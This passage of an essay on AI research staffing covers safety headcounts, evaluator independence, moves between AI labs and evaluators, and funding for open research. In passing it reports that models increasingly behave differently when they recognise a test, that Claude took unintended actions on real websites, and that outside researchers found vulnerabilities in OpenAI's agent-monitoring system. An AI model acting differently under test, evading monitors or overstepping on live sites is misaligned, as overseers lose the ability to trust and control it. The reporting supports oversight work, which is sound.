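Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, also found few people working to make AI safe, writing that they might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Mentat puts about 200 of them at OpenAI, while McAleese counted 15 there.

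Much of that gap probably arises because Olson doesn't define "safety," so her tally could include people who moderate content or write policy. Using her 373 instead of McAleese's figure for the companies raises their share of the field from 15% to about 42%. McAleese's numbers for researchers outside the companies are probably too low as well. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10, and said many Chinese groups were missing. Most safety researchers probably still work outside the companies, but the evidence isn't enough to establish how large that majority is.

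The number of outsiders who examine the companies' own systems matters more. Most university groups develop methods or study open models. McAleese classifies only three organisations as evaluators: METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute, with 100 people between them. A group that size can review a few companies' risk reports but almost certainly can't repeat the companies' own tests on every new model.

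### Careers that cross the line

Nobody seems to have counted moves between companies, evaluators and government, but individuals have moved in every direction. Beth Barnes worked with DeepMind's chief scientist and then at OpenAI before she founded METR, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. Dylan Scandinaro moved from safety work at Anthropic to head of preparedness at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

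Paul Christiano left OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for testing AI. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He will sit on Kolter's committee and be a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm.

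Such careers have benefits. Barnes could hardly have learned to test frontier models without working where companies build them, and Christiano brings OpenAI a government tester's view of its risks. But an official who examines a company this year may join it next year, and the public can't know whether that prospect affected the examination. There is no sign that it did in Christiano's case. The doubt arises because so few people are qualified that the same ones both work for the companies and examine them.

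### What insiders can change

Defenders of company jobs reply that insiders see models nobody else has seen and take part in decisions that outsiders can only comment on. The first point is clearly true. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models were safe to release, and that some were asking whether to train new ones at all. Outsiders can't join that debate on equal terms. It is also hard to see how a company could make its models safe without safety researchers.

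It is less clear whether insiders change decisions. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes lobbying colleagues, having lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and proposing a framework that nobody evaluated. Google signed and Turner left. This is only his account, and a military contract is harder to stop than a flawed safety test. In October 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing for a bigger say on safety, and staff from both companies and Google had joined public campaigns on AI policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). These employees also seem to feel they lack influence, since they would have less need to campaign publicly if they could easily change decisions from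 the inside.

A few years at an AI company can add to independent judgement later, if the person leaves and is free to talk. Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and his resignation post in September 2026 drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how calls by AI companies' chief executives for a slowdown then added to the public's attention. Coxon had more public influence by leaving, and people listened to him partly because he had worked at the companies.

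A stricter objection is that even safety staff help a company do harm. The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises people never to take a job at a frontier AI company, on the grounds that these companies mainly produce research that speeds up dangerous capabilities. This advice assumes that no company is on track to control superhuman AI. Someone who thinks the companies might manage to control it has a much stronger reason to help them.

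### Unwelcome findings

Company researchers do publish bad news about their own models. Just before Coxon resigned, OpenAI released several posts warning about its own technology. Newton argues that readers should take these seriously, although critics can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing or of seeking favourable regulation. (He also tells readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which is the kind of stake they need to know about.)

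On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Herbst (2026) points out in *The Clause That Can't Fire* that Axios revealed the same day that AI executives were privately planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe. Anthropic's disclosures about its tests didn't cover everything the industry feared.

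Other findings have stayed inside the companies. Over the past decade, Tiku writes, employees of platforms such as Facebook and YouTube have alleged or leaked evidence that their employers kept research on harm to users private. In 2018, however, Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor working at Facebook, told Axios that the company didn't hold researchers back from publishing results that reflected badly on it. Brad Carson, a former university president who now chairs a political group backed by Anthropic, said that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry wouldn't let them publish. He wouldn't name the firms, so nobody can check the claim, but he had little reason to invent it. The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper at Google is another case.

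In these examples, companies published findings about how models behave and held back findings about users or public policy. A plausible reason is that a warning about a model's behaviour also draws attention to its abilities and makes the company look careful, while a study of harm to users can lead to lawsuits and regulation. There are too few known cases to be confident in the pattern, and the published warnings can't show how much the companies withhold.

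### What outside evaluators can see

Insiders' advantage in access has narrowed since the first outside tests of frontier models. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* reports that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access to do a proper evaluation. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models in early 2026, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR also stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, an assurance that readers of a company's own safety paper rarely get.

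That October, an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published an account of the work. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. In these cases outsiders examined internal systems and reported unwelcome results, so their work was close to fully independent on that question.

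The companies can still end the arrangement. Apollo Research (2026) describes outside access as voluntary and gives an example of why this matters. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Evaluators detect this recognition mainly by reading a model's written reasoning, which they can do only if the company allows it. Confidentiality also limits what evaluators can tell the public. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts sensitive matters, including METR's relationships with the companies and their unreleased models, into six levels of secrecy.

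METR needs people who can follow safety arguments that depend on how a company trained its model. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that most people who can do this have offers from the AI companies, so METR competes directly with those companies for staff. It has to pay salaries mainly from donations, because taking the companies' money would compromise the independence that makes its reports worth reading.

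## Ways to keep researchers in public work

Like METR, universities and open-source projects struggle to compete with company pay. Governments, donors and universities have begun offering better pay, computing time, freedom to publish or steadier money for maintainers. Most of these efforts are new, and there are no good figures yet on whether they make researchers less likely to leave.

### Higher pay

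Average academic pay has fallen since 2001 after inflation, for AI researchers as for others, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of work by Akcigit and colleagues. Universities could reverse that decline, but matching company pay would be harder. Raising one professor's pay from the top-1% threshold in academia to the one in industry would cost about $1.55 million a year. The same money would give 77 doctoral students $20,000 more each. The gap may also be growing. Heath (2026), in *The fight to keep AI research in the open*, reports that it has widened from two or three times university pay a decade ago to more than ten times.

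Canada is trying to recruit researchers with public money. In August 2026 it named the first 64 of a planned 100 research chairs, part of a C$1.7 billion programme. University Affairs' *Ottawa announces 64 new research chairs in international talent attraction strategy* gives the cost of the 64 chairs as C$504 million over eight years, or about C$1 million a year per chair. That money supports each chair's research programme, so it isn't directly comparable to a salary. Canada has also offered 659 awards to doctoral students and postdocs. According to the research funder NSERC, these are worth C$84.3 million over three years, or about C$43,000 a year each.

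BetaKit's *Canada poaches 64 global scholars in bid to bolster domestic talent pipeline* reports that 48 of the 64 chairs went to people coming from the United States. Some told University Affairs that American politics or funding had influenced their decision to move. Chloé Arson, who studies underground energy systems, said there was no large-scale funding for projects like hers. In such cases, Canada probably saves research that would otherwise have shrunk. If a recruit would have done the same work in the United States, the move helps Canada but adds nothing to the research commons.

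The programme also provides little evidence about how to keep AI researchers in public work. Only five of the 64 chair titles include AI, mostly in combination with another subject such as semiconductors or electron microscopy. Canada was competing with universities that had lost federal money, which is much easier than competing with OpenAI. The new chairs don't start until July 2027.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that universities shouldn't try to match company offers, because teams and institutions matter more than stars. In their March 2026 essay, first published in *Nature* and reposted on Schneier on Security, they cite a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 in which larger teams had more impact, even after accounting for self-citation. They also point to LIGO, the collaboration that first detected gravitational waves. They want universities to raise the pay of doctoral students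 and postdocs and to limit raises for prominent professors.

Evidence that teams do well doesn't show how much one member matters. A reader replied that football is also a team sport, yet Cristiano Ronaldo makes his whole team better. Gofman's results also suggest that individuals matter, since students' start-ups escaped harm only when the university replaced the professor with someone of similar credentials. The essay also cites Google DeepMind as a strong institution, for AlphaFold, but DeepMind has since broken up that team, which shows that an institution can survive and still stop doing the work that made it valuable.

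Levelling pay by raising students' pay and limiting professors' pay directs money to younger researchers, who are the most likely to move to companies. However, the limits could drive out the supervisors those students came to work with.

### Computing time

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US public programme for researchers who lack computing power. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives academics access to computers, data and models from public bodies and companies. Its partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years.

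In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run the programme permanently. Google plans to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, or about $35 million every hour and a half (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the 2026 total for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at more than $720 billion.

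Comparing the $35 million with Google's spending exaggerates the gap, because much of what Google spends serves its customers, and the $35 million covers coordination and training while other budgets and donors supply the computers. The computing time researchers get is a better measure. NSF announced that one partner, Voltage Park, had promised a million chip-hours. Divided evenly among 900 teams, that would give each about 1,100 hours, or one eight-chip machine for six days. A team could pretrain the smallest Olmicro model several times with that, but the larger Olmo 3 would need more than the entire million.

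Such programmes therefore help most with small experiments, and they don't remove the reason for leaving that Gonzalez described. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars (Konwinski, 2026), and no public programme offers that much. The programme also depends partly on companies that recruit from the universities it serves. Its published results count projects and users, so they can't show whether free computing time has kept anyone in public research.

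NSF is also funding skilled support through about ten regional AI hubs, for which it has set aside $100 million. Granted's *NSF 26-513 Opens a Second AI Hub Competition* (2026) describes the money as paying for people rather than chips. Applications did not close until 4 November 2026. This seems a sensible use of the money, since a professor with chip-hours but no engineer may waste much of that time.

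### Freedom to publish and credit for software

Some researchers might accept less money for the freedom to publish. Schneier and Sanders cite evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication pay about 20% less than similar jobs that forbid it, so a company has to pay about 25% more to make up for secrecy. But that is less than half of the 63% pay gain that Akcigit and colleagues found among researchers who left, so universities can't rely on that freedom alone.

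A joint appointment could help professors stay in public work if they kept their university posts and their contracts guaranteed the right to publish, perhaps after a short fixed delay for patents. The company could save on salary, and the public would get the papers. A contractual right protects researchers much better than a manager's promise, because the publication approval rules reported at Google DeepMind in 2025 applied to people who had joined when publishing was easier.

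The main objection to joint appointments is Gofman's finding that students' start-ups suffer more when professors leave part-time than when they leave completely. Even if the company guarantees publication, students still lose some of their supervisor's time. The company could pay the university for the professor's time, and the university could use the money to hire a full-time colleague instead of waiting for the post to fall vacant. Without that, the department might be better off if the professor resigned.

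Schneier and Sanders also want tenure committees to reward academics who publish and maintain open-source software. This would cost little and would help professors who now have to choose between writing another paper and fixing a widely used program. But it would reach few people, since most recent PhD graduates don't have tenure-track posts. It might also encourage a burst of activity just before the tenure decision, like the one Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck found before job changes. Committees could discourage this by asking whether a candidate had maintained a project for several years. The amount of code would be a poor test because AI can now write so much of it.

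### The Laude Institute

Konwinski has put $100 million of his own money into the Laude Institute, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025 to support open computer science research. Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) presents the institute as a response to companies publishing less. The Information reported in June 2026 that Konwinski has also urged researchers not to work for Big Tech.

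The Laude Institute's small, fast grants, called Slingshots, had gone to 15 teams by June 2026. One of the teams built a test for AI models that Anthropic's chief executive mentioned at the launch of Claude 4, according to Heath. Larger grants go to university laboratories. The first was $3 million a year for five years to a new Berkeley lab due to open in 2027, according to *Andy Konwinski Launches $100M Laude Institute for Public-Focused AI*.

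Academic demand for AI research grants is strong. Laude Institute's *Announcing Moonshots // ONE* (2026) describes 125 proposals from 600 researchers at 47 institutions for using AI in science, health care, civic debate and job retraining. Eight teams won $250,000 each and six months to plan a $10 million laboratory. Smaller grants to 17 others brought the round's total to $4.1 million. The institute had not yet chosen the laboratories when Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Teams Recognized in Moonshots AI Competition* reported the results. These grants mostly pay academics to apply AI to social problems, so they do little for groups that want to train open models.

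A more serious objection is that the institute may speed up the departures it wants to prevent. The Laude Institute says its Slingshots help researchers turn their work into "startups or open source infrastructure", and a start-up can be sold to a frontier AI company. Konwinski also founded a venture capital firm, Laude Ventures, which SiliconANGLE (2025) calls a kind of sister organisation. Sanmi Koyejo, one of nine people who wrote the institute's founding blueprint on AI and society, has since joined Meta.

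Konwinski's larger plan is a shared research commons with enough computing power for academics to work near the frontier. People at his institute's Open Frontier meeting resolved to build it. He wants public money, philanthropy and company contributions to fund it, but he gives no budget in his essay. He accepts that the commons won't match the largest companies and hopes that having less computing power will lead researchers to ideas the companies overlook. Olmo Hybrid, which matched an earlier model with about half the training text, is a small example of the kind of work he hopes for. But limited computing power also prevents researchers from testing whether an idea works at large scale, which is often what they want to know.

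### Steady money for maintainers

Open source maintainers need fewer chips than model builders but more secure funding. A company can give a project money or pay its own employees to work on it. Both kinds of support are quick to arrange and quick to end. Zig, for example, lost Bun's donations. A foundation can collect money from several donors and hire people itself, so it can lose one donor without losing all its staff. Rust and OpenClaw both have foundations now.

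Foundations have weaknesses too. OpenClaw's foundation still leaves technical decisions to an OpenAI employee. A foundation's biggest donors may also expect its staff to fix the donors' problems first, and a small project may not attract enough donors to justify the paperwork of running a foundation. For such projects, a multi-year grant that pays one named maintainer would probably do more good than a foundation would.

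Funding open-source maintainers takes little money by the standards of AI. At the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues used to price Olmo 3, the $60,000 a year that Zig lost would pay for about 29 hours of that model's final training. Funding maintainers is probably the cheapest way to reduce the public loss, and it gets much less attention than offers to star researchers.

### What Apertus can and cannot do

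Schneier and Sanders hold up the Swiss model Apertus as an example for universities elsewhere. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. In September 2025 they released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the data, code and checkpoints. The developers used only openly available text and removed websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even from copies collected before the owners objected.

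Apertus is strongest where companies have less reason to invest. About 40% of its pretraining text is in languages other than English, and the text covers 1,811 languages. The table gives test scores, in per cent, from *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which compared pretrained models before any training as assistants.

| Model | General knowledge, in English | Regional knowledge, in 44 languages |
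|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 65 | 57 |
| Olmo 2, 32 billion | 72 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 76 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 83 | 70 |

Among these models, Apertus beat the other fully open model on regional knowledge but trailed it in English, and the open-weight models beat Apertus on both. It's unclear how much of the gap comes from excluding training text for legal and ethical reasons and how much from other choices.

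A model doesn't have to be the best to be useful. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider. A local company adapted the smaller version for the job, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that a news site in Basel uses Apertus to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who contradict themselves. Both could have used an open-weight Chinese or American model, so the main benefit of Apertus is knowing what went into it.

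The Apertus team released version 1.5 in July 2026, adding image support, a reasoning mode and the ability to handle texts four times as long. Public AI expected Apertus 2 in "months, not years" (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). Regular updates matter because a public model soon loses its users without them. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

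That leaves some research out of reach. James Landay, who heads Stanford HAI, argues in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that researchers need fully open models partly to test new designs at the scale where new behaviour appears. Apertus allows such tests only up to its own size. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as Apertus. Evaluators also cannot determine whether a particular company's model is safe by studying Apertus.

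Apertus is a promising but unproven way to keep researchers in public work. It offered academics a large project they could work on without joining a company. It also gave them experience that papers rarely cover. For example, the engineers had to work around a fault in the chip driver and patch the Linux kernel to stop machines from crashing. This experience makes people more attractive to companies, so some will probably leave. Even then, Switzerland will have trained people whom companies would otherwise have had to train themselves or hire from elsewhere.

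Other universities will find the example hard to follow. The main training run of the larger model took about 6 million chip-hours, six times Voltage Park's gift to NAIRR, and used up to 4,096 chips at once. Switzerland already had a public supercomputer with 10,752 chips. Researchers elsewhere can copy the code and the commitment to openness, but would need a government or donor to provide the machine.

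### People, compute or access

Suppose a public funder wants to support five people building fully open models for a year. The top-1% pay thresholds that Akcigit and colleagues found, adjusted for roughly 35% inflation since 2015, are about $530,000 in universities and $2.6 million in industry. The table compares these salaries with the cost of training at $2 per chip-hour.

| What the money buys | Amount | Cost |
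|---|---|---|
| Largest Olmicro model, one run | 21,500 chip-hours | $43,000 |
| Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters, final training | 1.4 million chip-hours | $2.75 million |
| Apertus with 70 billion parameters, main run | 6 million chip-hours | $12 million |
| Five people at the university threshold | 1 year | $2.6 million |
| Five people at the industry threshold | 1 year | $13 million |

Employing the university team for a year costs about as much as one final training run of Olmo 3. At industry pay, the same five people would cost slightly more than the Apertus training run. Most researchers earn less than these pay thresholds, but the table leaves out pensions, offices and failed experiments.

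Five people would also be too few for a model of that size. Olmo 3 had 30 core contributors, and paying 30 people at the university threshold would cost about $16 million a year, close to the estimated $15 million cost of all the model's computing. A funder who wants another Olmo 3 therefore has to spend roughly equal amounts on people and compute, and either would be wasted without the other. For models the size of Olmicro, the money should clearly go to people, since a year's pay for five would cover about 60 training runs.

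Access to company models looks cheap compared with hiring developers. Jarred Sumner estimated that the $165,000 cost of rewriting Bun with such a model was far less than three developers' pay for a year. A small public team could use these tools to do engineering that once needed a large one. But Bun had thorough tests to check the result, and much research has no equivalent.

Companies and governments can also withdraw access. In June 2026 Anthropic drew criticism for a policy that could quietly worsen its model's answers when users seemed to be training competing systems. Konwinski reports that the company reversed the policy. Then, according to Stanford HAI, an American export-control order forced Anthropic to take two of its newest models offline. A public laboratory that had replaced its engineers with those models would have had to stop work. Access also cannot replace fully open models,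 because the training data stays secret.

If AI keeps taking on more of the research, each researcher will be able to run more experiments, and a lack of compute or good models may hold public teams back more than a lack of staff. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. However, Decrypt, a technology news site, reported in October that about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Both companies still depended on people to choose worthwhile problems and recognise bad results, and public teams would too.

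A funder with a fixed budget should therefore pay for people first and commit that funding for a long time. A team can't plan its next model if its funding may end with the current one, as Ai2's staff had reason to fear. Compute should match the size of model the team can handle. Contracts for access to company models should be short, since prices and quality change within months, and the team should keep an open-weight model ready in case access ends.
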